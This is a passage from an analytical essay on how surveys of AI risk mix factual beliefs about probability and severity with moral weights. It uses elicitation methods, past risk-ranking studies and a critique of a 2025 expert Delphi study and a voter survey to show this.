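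The form of the question matters even more. In one experiment, respondents who were asked how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die gave an average answer of 393. Other respondents were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and were asked how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. Both questions are about the same death rate, but the average answers differ by a factor of more than 60.

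People's answers also shift towards numbers mentioned in the question. In another experiment, people estimated the yearly deaths from 40 causes after being told either that motor accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year or that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were true, but the group told about electrocution gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. A threshold of one million deaths could shift answers to an AI survey in the same way. Researchers can check for this by giving some respondents a threshold of 100,000 and asking how likely different death tolls above it are.

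### Three ways to ask for moral weight

Swing weighting asks how much a move from worst to best on one kind of harm matters against the same move on another. A question about AI might read:

> Last year, AI systems caused 1,000 deaths in your country, helped criminals steal $10 billion from households, and wrongly refused 200,000 people a job, a loan or a benefit. If you could completely undo one of these harms, which would you choose? If undoing that harm is worth 100 points, how many points is undoing each of the others worth?

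A respondent might give 100 points to the deaths, 50 to the thefts and 40 to the refusals. Dividing the points by the amounts produces the weights:

| Harm | Change | Points | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 to none | 100 | 0.1 per death |
| Money stolen | $10 billion to none | 50 | 0.005 per $1 million |
| Wrongful refusals | 200,000 to none | 40 | 0.0002 per refusal |

This person counts one death as equal to $20 million in thefts (0.1 / 0.005 = 20) or to 500 wrongful refusals (0.1 / 0.0002 = 500).

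The points can only be interpreted alongside the amounts, which respondents easily forget. If the question had mentioned 2,000 deaths, undoing them should have been worth four times as much as undoing the thefts, instead of twice as much. Someone who feels that lives matter most may still answer 100, 50 and 40. Those answers would then imply $10 million per death, half the earlier figure, even though the person's values have not changed. Researchers can detect this by showing different amounts to different respondents.

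Swing weighting also assumes that harms add up, so that the importance of one does not depend on the level of another. Caulkins and colleagues give a counterexample from drugs. People can't stop using water, but it does them no damage, while arsenic is deadly but nobody wants to take it. The serious problem is a substance that is both harmful and hard to give up, and adding separate scores does not capture that combination. An AI survey would make the same error if it awarded separate points for "spreads quickly" and "damages computers", since a program that spreads everywhere but does nothing is harmless. It is safer to list only final losses such as deaths, stolen money and lost homes.

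A person trade-off asks how many people on one side balance a given number on the other. Health economists have used it to compare treatments. For AI, the question could be:

> Two programmes cost the same. One prevents hospital AI errors that would kill 10 people. The other stops automated systems from wrongly refusing benefits to a larger number of people. How many people would the second programme have to protect for the two to be equally good?

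If the answer is 5,000, one wrongful refusal weighs 10 / 5,000, or one five-hundredth of a death. The arithmetic is easier than in swing weighting, but the question is harder to accept, and some people will say that no number of refusals could equal ten deaths. The survey should offer that answer and report it separately, because replacing it with a huge number would assign a weight that the respondent rejects.

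A respondent's answers to different trade-off questions may also contradict each other. A person who equates one death with 500 refusals, and one refusal with 20 privacy breaches, should equate one death with 10,000 breaches. If the same person says 1,000 when asked directly, the researcher has two weights for a privacy breach, one ten times the other, and no good way to choose between them. Showing respondents the contradiction and letting them resolve it is better than taking an average.

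In a paired comparison, respondents only have to choose which of two outcomes is worse. A researcher might ask, "Which is worse: an AI error that kills 10 people, or an automated system that wrongly refuses benefits to 5,000?" and vary the second number from one respondent to the next. Perhaps 80% say the deaths are worse when the alternative is 1,000 refusals, 50% when it is 5,000, and 25% when it is 20,000. The group splits evenly at 5,000, so a refusal again weighs one five-hundredth of a death for the group as a whole.

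A shorter method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into weights. If 80% call A worse than B, A gets four times the weight of B (80 / 20). These weights can be badly misleading because the share of votes measures how widely people agree, not how much worse they think A is. If 99 of 100 people consider a death worse than a stolen phone, the formula makes the death 99 times as bad, although all 99 may think it a million times as bad.

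Paired comparisons are easy enough for very large surveys. *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury* (Salomon and colleagues, 2012) used them to survey more than 30,000 people, in households in five countries and online, and found similar answers almost everywhere. But the survey asked which of two people was healthier, a question with less moral content than whether a death is worse than a wrongful refusal. Paired comparisons also produce a weight for the group but reveal little about any one member, so they suit a national survey better than a panel of twenty experts.

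### Very large numbers

All three methods are harder to use for catastrophes, because people's concern hardly grows with the number of victims. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked Americans how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

An AI survey could go wrong in the same way. A respondent who gives 100 points to preventing 1,000 deaths and 300 points to preventing a million has valued each death in the larger disaster at less than one three-hundredth of a death in the smaller. Perhaps a few people would defend that on reflection, but most probably failed to picture the difference between the two numbers.

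The error would affect the comparison between the two sides of the AI debate if people who put catastrophe first are used to multiplying by large numbers and people who put everyday harm first are not. Part of the measured difference in their moral weights would then be a difference in arithmetic. One remedy is to tell respondents what their answers imply ("You count about 333 deaths in the large disaster as equal to one death in the small one") and ask whether they agree. Another is to find the weight of a single death using small, familiar numbers, multiply it by the number of deaths in the large disaster, and ask whether respondents accept the result. This second remedy assumes that the millionth death matters as much as the first, so respondents need a chance to say that it doesn't, or that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths.

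A survey that leaves these questions out still implies answers to them. The MIT study's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage equates one death with $100,000 in damage, whether or not the experts would have chosen that figure.

### Bullets, reactors and drugs

The best-known attempt to settle a public dispute by separating facts from values concerned police ammunition. In the mid-1970s the Denver police wanted to adopt hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact. The police argued that these bullets would stop a dangerous suspect more reliably, while opponents expected them to cause terrible wounds. Each side brought experts who argued for or against a bullet as a whole. In *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman describe how they split the dispute into a question of fact and a question of values.

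Officials and members of the public judged hypothetical bullets that differed in three respects: how well they stopped a person, how badly they injured that person and how much they threatened bystanders. Their judgements revealed how much weight they gave to each. Ballistics experts rated 80 real bullets on the same three scales, without saying which one the police should use. The researchers then combined the answers:

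acceptability = (weight × stopping power) + (weight × mildness of injury) + (weight × safety of bystanders)

The city council gave the three considerations equal weight. The calculation identified a bullet that stopped people better than the one the police were using without injuring them more, and the city adopted it.

Denver was lucky that such a bullet existed. If every gain in stopping power had meant worse wounds, people who weighted the two differently would have preferred different bullets, and they could only have used the method to find out why. The equal weights were also a political compromise, which did not require the parties' values to converge. Still, the procedure replaced a dispute between rival experts with two questions that different people could answer.

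The experts in Denver could fire test shots, so their ratings had a firmer basis than any forecast of an AI catastrophe. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, later complained that policymakers overlook methods for coping with uncertainty in scientific judgements. For AI, the formula should therefore use the experts' full ranges, since a single best guess would hide how little they know.

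Ratings of nuclear power show what a survey can miss when it asks only "How risky is it?" *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared risk experts with three groups of other Americans: students, members of the League of Women Voters, and business and professional people from a local club. Everyone rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, giving the least risky a 10 and anything 20 times as risky a 200. Students and League members ranked nuclear power riskiest, while the experts ranked it 20th.

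League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, but gave it the lowest estimate when the researchers asked how many people each item kills in an average year. Overestimating deaths therefore does not seem to explain their risk ratings. Across the 25 items with official or calculated death rates, the experts' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the other groups.

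The researchers also asked how many times more people would die in a disastrous year than in an ordinary one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly and had about a one-in-two-million chance of happening in any one year. The researchers concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between respondents' low estimates of deaths in an ordinary year and their high ratings of nuclear power's risk.

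The public's estimate of severity in the worst case differed from the official study's. A researcher who had only the answers about an average year would have seen that the public expected few deaths, and might have attributed the whole dispute to values.

But *Rating the Risks* does not settle how much values contributed. Lay risk ratings also rose with how much people dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought a mishap was to kill. Together with the death estimates for normal and disastrous years, dread and perceived lethality predicted the risk ratings of students and League members almost perfectly. Perceived lethality is a belief about severity, but dread could come from a belief, a value or both. Nobody asked respondents how much a death from radiation should count compared with a death from a car accident, so the source of the remaining difference is unclear.

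In research on drugs, experts went further and both scored and weighted the harms. *Drug Harms in the UK* (2010), by Nutt, King and Phillips, describes a meeting at which specialists scored 20 drugs from 0 to 100 on 16 kinds of harm. Nine were harms to users, such as death or dependence, and seven were harms to other people, such as crime or damage to families. The group combined the scores using swing weighting. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug, ahead of heroin and crack cocaine.

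The critics first objected to the weights. Caulkins and colleagues note that the experts gave deaths caused directly by a drug 80% of the weight they gave deaths related to it in other ways. That figure is a value judgement, and they think the public should not leave such choices to scientists without asking whether the scientists' values match the electorate's.

Their other main objection is that the ranking mixed harm to one person with harm to a whole society. The experts scored harm to users per person and harm to others mainly as a national total. The formula gave harm to users 46% of the weight and harm to others 54%. Tobacco scored 37 for users and 17 for others, so its overall score was 0.46 × 37 + 0.54 × 17, or about 26. GHB, a sedative that some people take at parties, scored 37 and 2, for an overall score of 19. Britain had 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users, yet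 the ranking made tobacco look only a third more harmful.

Critics could make this argument because the study published the components of its scores. A reader who thinks the law should concern itself only with harm to others can drop the first term and get 17 for tobacco and 2 for GHB, a ratio of more than eight to one. Readers can't make this adjustment when a survey reports only a final ranking.

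In a critique on the website of CEDRO, a drug research centre in Amsterdam, Peter Cohen questioned whether experts' estimates could produce a ratio scale, on which a score of 50 means exactly half as harmful as 100. His doubt applies equally to AI, and is one reason to ask for estimates in deaths and dollars wherever possible, since these have a natural zero and a unit that everyone understands.

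Nutt admitted that his approach was imperfect but called it "good enough to be useful", according to Medical Xpress (2011). He added that politicians already reduce each drug's harms to a single point when they decide how to classify it. That is a fair answer to people who dislike simple scores, but it doesn't explain why a committee of specialists should choose the weights.

An American team has since repeated the exercise in *US drug policy does not align with experts’ rankings of drug harms* (Broman and colleagues, 2026). Over two days, 17 experts scored 19 drugs on 18 kinds of harm. Fentanyl scored highest, with 90 points, and magic mushrooms lowest, with 3. This time harm to users explicitly included the number of people affected. Lawrence Phillips, who co-wrote the British study and led the American meeting, told participants that earlier panels had also considered the number affected.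 His statement conflicts with the critics' account of the British scores.

The experts again set the weights themselves. Broman and colleagues then varied the weights to see how the ranking changed. This check can show that a result holds under many different values, which would make the choice of weights less important. If the ranking changes, somebody still has to decide whose weights to use.

### Who should answer which part?

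The Denver study suggests that experts should estimate probability and severity while a wider public sets the weights. A virologist knows more than a bus driver about how a disease spreads, but has no special knowledge of how many stolen dollars are as bad as a death. Letting the public set the weights also has a democratic justification. Mayo (1985), in *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards*, objected that the public had too little say in decisions about nuclear technology, toxic waste and substances that cause cancer, even though public concern about them was growing.

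*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Florig and colleagues, 2001) describes a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built around a similar division. Specialists write a short summary of each risk, with estimates of deaths, injuries and uncertainty. Non-specialists then rank the risks, first alone and then in groups. The researchers developed the method using the risks to pupils at a fictional school. Because everyone works from the same estimates, less of the disagreement should come from different beliefs about the risks, provided that participants accept the summaries.

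That condition may fail for AI. Slovic and colleagues argue that all risk assessment is partly subjective, because somebody has to decide which accidents to consider and how to fill gaps in the data. They add that experts can be as overconfident as anyone else once they go beyond their data. Members of the public who distrust an official probability are not necessarily confusing facts with values, and the researchers think it would be a mistake to exclude them from assessing risks. Experts on AI risk disagree, so a single summary of their views would have to favour one side or give a very wide range.

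Choosing which harms to count is also a value judgement, and it comes before any weighting. A panel in New Zealand added spiritual damage and harm between generations to the list of drug harms. The American panel added withdrawal and legal consequences. Any harm missing from the list gets a weight of zero, so an AI survey that counts only deaths and dollars gives surveillance no weight. People outside the expert panel should therefore help write the list.

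People who have suffered a harm may also know more about its severity than specialists do. Broman and colleagues included three experts who had used drugs and recovered. Someone refused benefits by an automated system could explain how a missed payment leads to debt or eviction, which an engineer might never learn from the error rate. Letting only professionals judge severity would lose this information.

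The public's weights may be unstable, because most people have never thought about how a loss of privacy compares with a loss of money and may make up an answer that they would change the next day. Averaging the answers can also hide a deep split. If half of a country considers a death as bad as $1 million in thefts and the other half considers it as bad as $19 million, the average is $10 million, a view that neither half holds.

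Who should answer which parts of the survey depends on its purpose. A government that needs one ranking can combine experts' beliefs with the public's moral weights. But a researcher who wants to explain why two groups of experts rank AI risks differently needs every expert to answer all three parts, because applying the public's weights to both groups would remove any difference between the groups' values from the calculation.

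### A specimen questionnaire

The following questions compare a catastrophic harm, an AI-assisted biological attack, with an everyday one, AI-assisted fraud. Half of the respondents should get questions 4 and 5 first, to test whether thinking about probability changes the weights people give.

1. Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, what is the chance that attackers who used AI to plan or carry out a biological attack will kill at least one million people? Assume that no government passes new AI laws. Give your answer both as a percentage and as "1 in ___". Three judges, named below, will decide unclear cases.
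2. Assume that this attack has happened. Spread 100% over these numbers of deaths: 1 to 3 million, 3 to 30 million, more than 30 million. Do the same for the economic damage, using the ranges provided.
3. Over the same five years and under the same assumption about laws, how much money will people worldwide lose to fraud in which criminals use AI-generated voices, pictures or text? Spread 100% over the ranges provided.
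4. Two programmes cost the same and are certain to work. One saves 10 lives. The other prevents thefts from ordinary households. How much money would the second have to protect for the two to be equally good? You may answer "no amount".
5. Answer question 4 again for a programme that saves one million lives. If your two answers imply different values for a life, do you want to change either of them?
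6. Taking everything into account, how many times more important is the risk of the attack than the risk of fraud?

Question 4 doesn't mention AI, so respondents can answer it whatever they think of the technology. If researchers suspect that people consider a death worse when an AI system was involved, they can add a second version of the question that names the cause.

In Question 6, respondents give the priority ratio, which is how many times more important they rate one risk than another. The researcher can also calculate this ratio from their other answers. Suppose three respondents all expect an average of 5 million deaths and $5 trillion in damage from the attack, and $150 billion in losses from fraud. They weigh a dollar of economic damage the same as a dollar lost to fraud.

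| | Probability of the attack | Weight of one death | Score of the attack | Score of fraud | Priority ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik | 1% | $5 million | $300 billion | $150 billion | 2 |
| Fay | 1% | $1 million | $100 billion | $150 billion | 0.67 |
| Gus | 0.3% | $5 million | $90 billion | $150 billion | 0.6 |

Erik's score for the attack, for example, is 1% × (5 million × $5 million + $5 trillion) = $300 billion. Erik ranks the attack first, while Fay and Gus rank fraud first. Fay differs from Erik only in how much a death counts, and Gus differs from Erik only in how likely he thinks the attack is.

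If Erik answers question 6 with 20 instead of 2, his other answers don't fully explain that number. He may care about a kind of harm that the list omits, reject multiplying by a small probability, or have answered an earlier question carelessly. An interviewer can show him both numbers and ask which one he stands by.

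## What did the 2025 Delphi study of 272 AI experts separate?

The specimen questionnaire compares two risks, but the MIT Delphi study covered 24, so its designers had to ask about each one more briefly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts how likely each risk was to do various amounts of harm, and separately which risks concerned them most. They never asked how much one kind of harm matters compared with another, but the scale they gave the experts already contained answers to that.

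### How the experts answered

The experts worked in 37 countries, mostly in North America and Europe. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Nearly half were at universities, and only nine worked for companies that build the most advanced AI. Some were invited and others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may worry more about AI than other experts.

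In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them in writing. After reading each other's comments, they could revise their ratings in October and again in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short on purpose and admit that experts may have imagined different policies.

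Each risk was a broad topic, such as false information or environmental harm, with no list of events that would count. One expert's comment illustrates the problem with the statistical formula that doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions have made certain groups of patients look healthier than they were, so that some of them missed a transplant and died. An expert could count all those deaths or only the ones a better test would have prevented, and it was also unclear what to count if the patients could not have got the better test. Two experts who knew all the same facts could therefore have placed their points at different levels.

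### What they expected by 2030

These five risks had the highest mean severity, an average across the five levels:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Same chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
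| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems become able to do things like deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether or not anyone intends harm. "Competitive dynamics" is a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, and deliberate propaganda was a separate risk.

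The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. Even with mitigations, no risk fell below 5%. These percentages cannot be added together to get the overall chance of a catastrophe, because one disaster could fall under several categories. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

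The results do not follow the usual division between catastrophic and everyday harm. People generally treat wrong answers from chatbots as an everyday problem, yet the experts who rated false information gave it about a one in eight chance of causing catastrophe within five years. Some of these experts may expect far more damage than outsiders do. The definition of "catastrophic" was also broad enough to include many small losses that add up.

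The experts rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so the rows of the table come from different, overlapping groups. For example, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 71 in false information. Part of the difference between 21.5% and 12.8% could therefore reflect who answered. Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about their own specialty and that few on the panel had any record as forecasters, so all the figures may also be too high. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, though for much deadlier events.

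The experts may also have been deeply split, which the averages would not show. The mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would be the same if four fifths of the experts had said 5% and the rest 87.5%.

### The moral weights inside the scale

The researchers defined each level of harm in ten ways, one for each kind of harm. These are four of the ten definitions for the top three levels:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
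|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule |

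Every row of the scale implies exchange rates between harms. At the threshold of catastrophe, for example, one death is equivalent to $100,000. One expert unintentionally showed how low this figure is. The expert wrote that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, this would count as catastrophic on the scale, even though society as a whole might be flourishing. That means a year of unemployment for one of these engineers is treated as equivalent to a death.

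US government agencies usually value a prevented death at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They derive this "value of a statistical life" from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their own risk of dying. This figure is about a hundred times the rate in the Delphi study. At $10 million per death, a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion would equal 10,000 deaths, which counts only as severe on the study's scale.

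The implied value of a death also changes from level to level. Severe harm begins at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which makes one casualty equal to $1 million. At the next threshold, catastrophe, one casualty equals $100,000. In an early draft it would have equaled $10,000, because catastrophe began at $10 billion. Six experts tested the draft and found that threshold too low, partly because cybercrime already costs more than $10 billion a year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion for this practical reason, and the change multiplied the implied value of a death by ten. It also left a loss of $50 billion without a level, and one expert asked where to put it.

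Other thresholds imply very different values for a human life. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasts on the website Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Those thresholds equate one death with $200 million, which is 2,000 times the Delphi study's figure. Probably nobody involved in either project values a life at the amount its thresholds imply. Both projects needed thresholds to sort outcomes, and dividing any threshold for losses by one for deaths gives a dollar figure per death.

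The researchers acknowledge that harms defined at the same severity level may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression but do not claim to know. They think fixing the scale would take a separate Delphi study. That study would have to settle moral questions as well as factual ones.

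When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it by the most severe one, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. This differs from the simple model of a risk's score, in which separate harms add up. An attack that costs $5 billion is rated severe, and it would get the same rating if it also killed 50 people.

The mean severity in the results contains a further value judgement. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, it is the average of the levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities. A step from severe to catastrophic therefore counts the same as a step from negligible to minor. Here are two invented risks, with the smallest average loss that would fit each set of probabilities:

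| | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity | Smallest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | About $50 million |
| Risk B | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 3.5 | About $20 billion |

The two risks have the same mean severity, although B's average loss is at least $20 billion and A's could be 400 times smaller. This helps explain why, in the real results, false information scores within 0.05 points of dangerous capabilities even though its chance of catastrophe is little more than half as large. Anyone who cares mainly about total deaths or dollars needs a different measure to rank the risks. The measure that Saeri and colleagues call mean severity combines severity with probability and a set of moral weights.

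The probability of catastrophe avoids that averaging, but it still mixes different kinds of harm. Suppose Hana thinks there is a 20% chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost $150 billion, and Ivo thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI-designed virus will kill a million people. Both would put 20 points on "catastrophic" for their own topic. At $10 million per death, Ivo's outcome is about 67 times as bad as Hana's.

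The experts' comments suggest that they had different harms in mind. One rated disinformation by its effect on democracy, because that definition seemed most relevant, and found serious harm overwhelmingly likely. Another wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than "$20b per year" and so were catastrophic, apparently spreading the $100 billion threshold over five years. A third described how an AI system with access to a laboratory might create a virus that "kills humanity". All three were writing about the top level of harm or the one just below it.

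The scale did not fit one of the 24 risks, the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, because none of the ten definitions mentioned harm to AI systems. The researchers told the experts to adapt the definition for human rights, and many found this difficult. One expert was almost certain that there was no risk, but thought that if this was wrong, people might cause more suffering than all factory farming to date. The scale had no suitable place to record that belief. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

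### Why did severity and concern differ?

All 272 experts also saw the full list and could choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and deliberate disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the leading risk received only about twice the share expected by chance.

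Some risks ranked much higher on one list than on the other. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and unsafe use in a medical emergency, ranked eighth among the top concerns but only 20th by mean severity.

The gap between the two lists could come from a difference in who answered. Only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, but all 272 could name it as a concern. Across all the risks, the number of experts who rated severity ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside the experts' own fields may have been more salient to them. Stories about teenagers who confided in chatbots before taking their own lives, for example, are easy to remember. If non-specialists chose overreliance because they thought it more dangerous than the specialists did,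 the gap comes from different beliefs.

The researchers also suggest that concern may reflect things the severity scale does not fully capture. Their definition of overreliance mentions lost autonomy and weaker social ties, but neither is among the ten kinds of harm. Someone could expect overreliance to cause few deaths and modest financial losses, rate its severity accordingly, and still worry about it more than almost any other risk. That worry would partly reflect their values, but it would also depend on how much autonomy they expect people to lose, which is a question of fact.

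The written comments suggest another explanation, that some experts chose the problems they thought least likely to be solved. One left out privacy breaches as probable but fixable, and named overreliance as a top concern because it would be hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. Another chose the loss of human agency because it was likely to be neglected, and because the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes might come before 2030. These experts were judging tractability, neglect or harm after 2030. None of these is a moral weight, although concern for the distant future may partly reflect one. The researchers published only a selection of comments, so it is unclear how many experts reasoned this way.

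Different ways of counting may also explain part of the gap. Mean severity depends on everyone who rated a risk, while a risk can rank high among top concerns if a committed minority chooses it. The categories also overlap. An expert worried about bioweapons could choose "dangerous capabilities", "weapons and cyberattacks", or both, using two of their three choices on the same fear. This may be why dangerous capabilities ranked first by severity but only tied for fourth among top concerns.

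Overreliance is therefore weak evidence of a difference in moral weights. At least one expert ranked it highly because they considered it tractable, and the comparison mixes specialists' answers with everyone else's.

### Which disagreements were about facts?

For each risk, the experts also rated how vulnerable AI developers, users, the general public and other groups were, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues think the experts' disagreement over vulnerability was largely empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They think disagreement over responsibility was largely normative, because it depends on how people weigh direct and indirect causes and who they believe should be legally liable.

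This reading of the two questions is sensible, but the researchers did not test it, and some comments do not fit it well. One expert agreed that attacks on AI systems ultimately hurt users but refused to call users highly vulnerable, because the attackers target developers and the companies that run the systems. That disagreement is about the meaning of "vulnerable", so more data about attacks would not settle it.

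The responsibility question was more factual than the label "normative" suggests. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for one rating. Only obligation is clearly a value judgement. One expert argued about obligation by comparing chatbot makers to solar panel manufacturers, who in that expert's view owe nothing to unemployed coal miners. Another thought developers bore less responsibility for biased results because nobody can trace a case of discrimination to a particular training decision. Better research tools could prove that claim wrong. Two people with identical values could therefore give different ratings because they disagree about what developers can do.

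The experts' typical severity ratings clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed most about the extremes and differed sharply over how many points to put on "catastrophic". The widest disagreements concerned risks with no past cases to learn from, including dangerous capabilities, power centralization and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's. For cybercrime and similar risks, the experts could start from existing records.

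At least some of this disagreement was about facts. One expert expected AI systems in 2030 to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, thought that misaligned systems might go undetected, and judged catastrophe quite likely. Another expected many specialised systems with narrow goals, which would go wrong more often but do less damage each time. In principle, they could find out by 2030 whose forecast was more accurate.

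Values could still affect how many points someone put on "catastrophic", because several of the definitions require judgement. Two people might agree on every event in a country's move towards one-party rule but disagree about whether it amounts to an authoritarian takeover. Counting deaths requires less judgement. If the researchers had asked separately for the chances of a million deaths and a collapse of democracy, they could have checked whether the experts disagreed more about the outcome that is harder to define.

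### What a reanalysis could test

Saeri and colleagues list the panel's regions, employers, genders and areas of expertise, but they don't report severity or concern separately for any of these groups, so their paper doesn't show whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers answered differently. Their data are public, and if the files link each person's answers to different questions, other researchers could look for such differences.

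A researcher could test whether outsiders' beliefs explain the gap by looking only at experts who rated the severity of both overreliance and dangerous capabilities. Most experts rated several risks, and the 272 experts made 2,296 claims of expertise, or more than eight each on average. If those who rated both risks also considered overreliance much less severe but named it a top concern almost as often, outsiders' beliefs could not explain the gap.

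The researcher could also compare fields by grouping people according to whether most of their claimed expertise is in discrimination and privacy or in misalignment and dangerous capabilities. If both groups gave similar probabilities for the same risks but named different top concerns, values or views about tractability would probably explain the difference. If their probabilities differed too, at least part of the disagreement would come from their beliefs about probability. The researcher could also check whether people chose the risks they expected mitigations to reduce the least, which would suggest that views about tractability influenced their choices.

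Both tests would miss some of the most relevant experts. A discrimination specialist who claimed no expertise in dangerous capabilities never gave a probability for them. That specialist may have left dangerous capabilities off the list of concerns because they seemed unlikely, or because harm to people who are suffering now seemed more important, and the data would look the same either way. Views probably differ least among the people who claimed expertise in both areas.

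It would be easier to find out how much the ranking depends on numbering the levels from 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech publishes the average number of points each level received for each risk, so anyone could replace the numbers 1 to 5 with weights that rise more steeply and recalculate the ranking. But no weights could separate deaths from dollars within a level, because the experts never reported them separately. To separate them, the researchers would have to ask each expert how many of their "catastrophic" points stood for more than a million deaths.

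## Do surveys of different groups find different beliefs or different values?

In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues used a single scale that combined deaths, dollars and lost rights. Other researchers have asked about likelihood and harm separately, and some have put the same questions to AI experts and the public. They found that the two groups expect different things. It is harder to tell whether the groups also have different values, because the questions that come closest to asking about values mostly measure something else.

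### Likelihood and impact on separate sliders

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 machine-learning researchers and 396 registered US voters about 18 risks, from discrimination and lost privacy to terrorist attacks and human extinction. Respondents rated how likely each risk was "in the next decade or two" on a slider from 0% to 100%, and how much impact it would have on a second slider from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

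Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both sliders. The difference was about twice as large for impact (a regression coefficient of 0.65) as for likelihood (0.31). If these coefficients are on the log-odds scale, which is usual for this kind of model, an expert likelihood rating of 40% corresponds to a voter rating of about 48%, and an expert impact rating of 50 out of 100 corresponds to a voter rating of about 66.

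Voters and experts agreed much more about how the risks compare with each other. Both groups thought existential risks were far less likely than economic or ethical ones, and far more damaging. They differed most over misuse, such as terrorism, which voters rated as more likely and more damaging, relative to other risks, than experts did. Voters also thought existential risks were more likely than experts did.

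Gruetzemacher and colleagues overstate their findings when they say the results effectively nullify the debate over whether near-term or long-term risks should come first. An average can hide two opposed camps of experts, and everyone in the expert group had published at one of three machine-learning conferences, so the survey never compared AI safety researchers with ethicists. The experts may also not be typical of those invited, since only 120 of the 8,000 agreed to take part.

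The impact slider has no units, so a rating can depend on both how much harm a person expects and how much they care about it. Two people who both expect biased software to deprive 200,000 people of a job could rate that "moderate" and "major" because they care about discrimination to different degrees. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat the slider as a measure of severity and suggest that people who disagree about impact should study how the harm would unfold. But the voters' higher impact ratings could reflect different beliefs, different values or both.

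The two sliders also did not always describe the same event. One likelihood question was about "a global financial meltdown", while the matching impact question was about "financial problems" caused by AI. Multiplying the two answers would combine the chance of a meltdown with the harm from problems that might be much milder.

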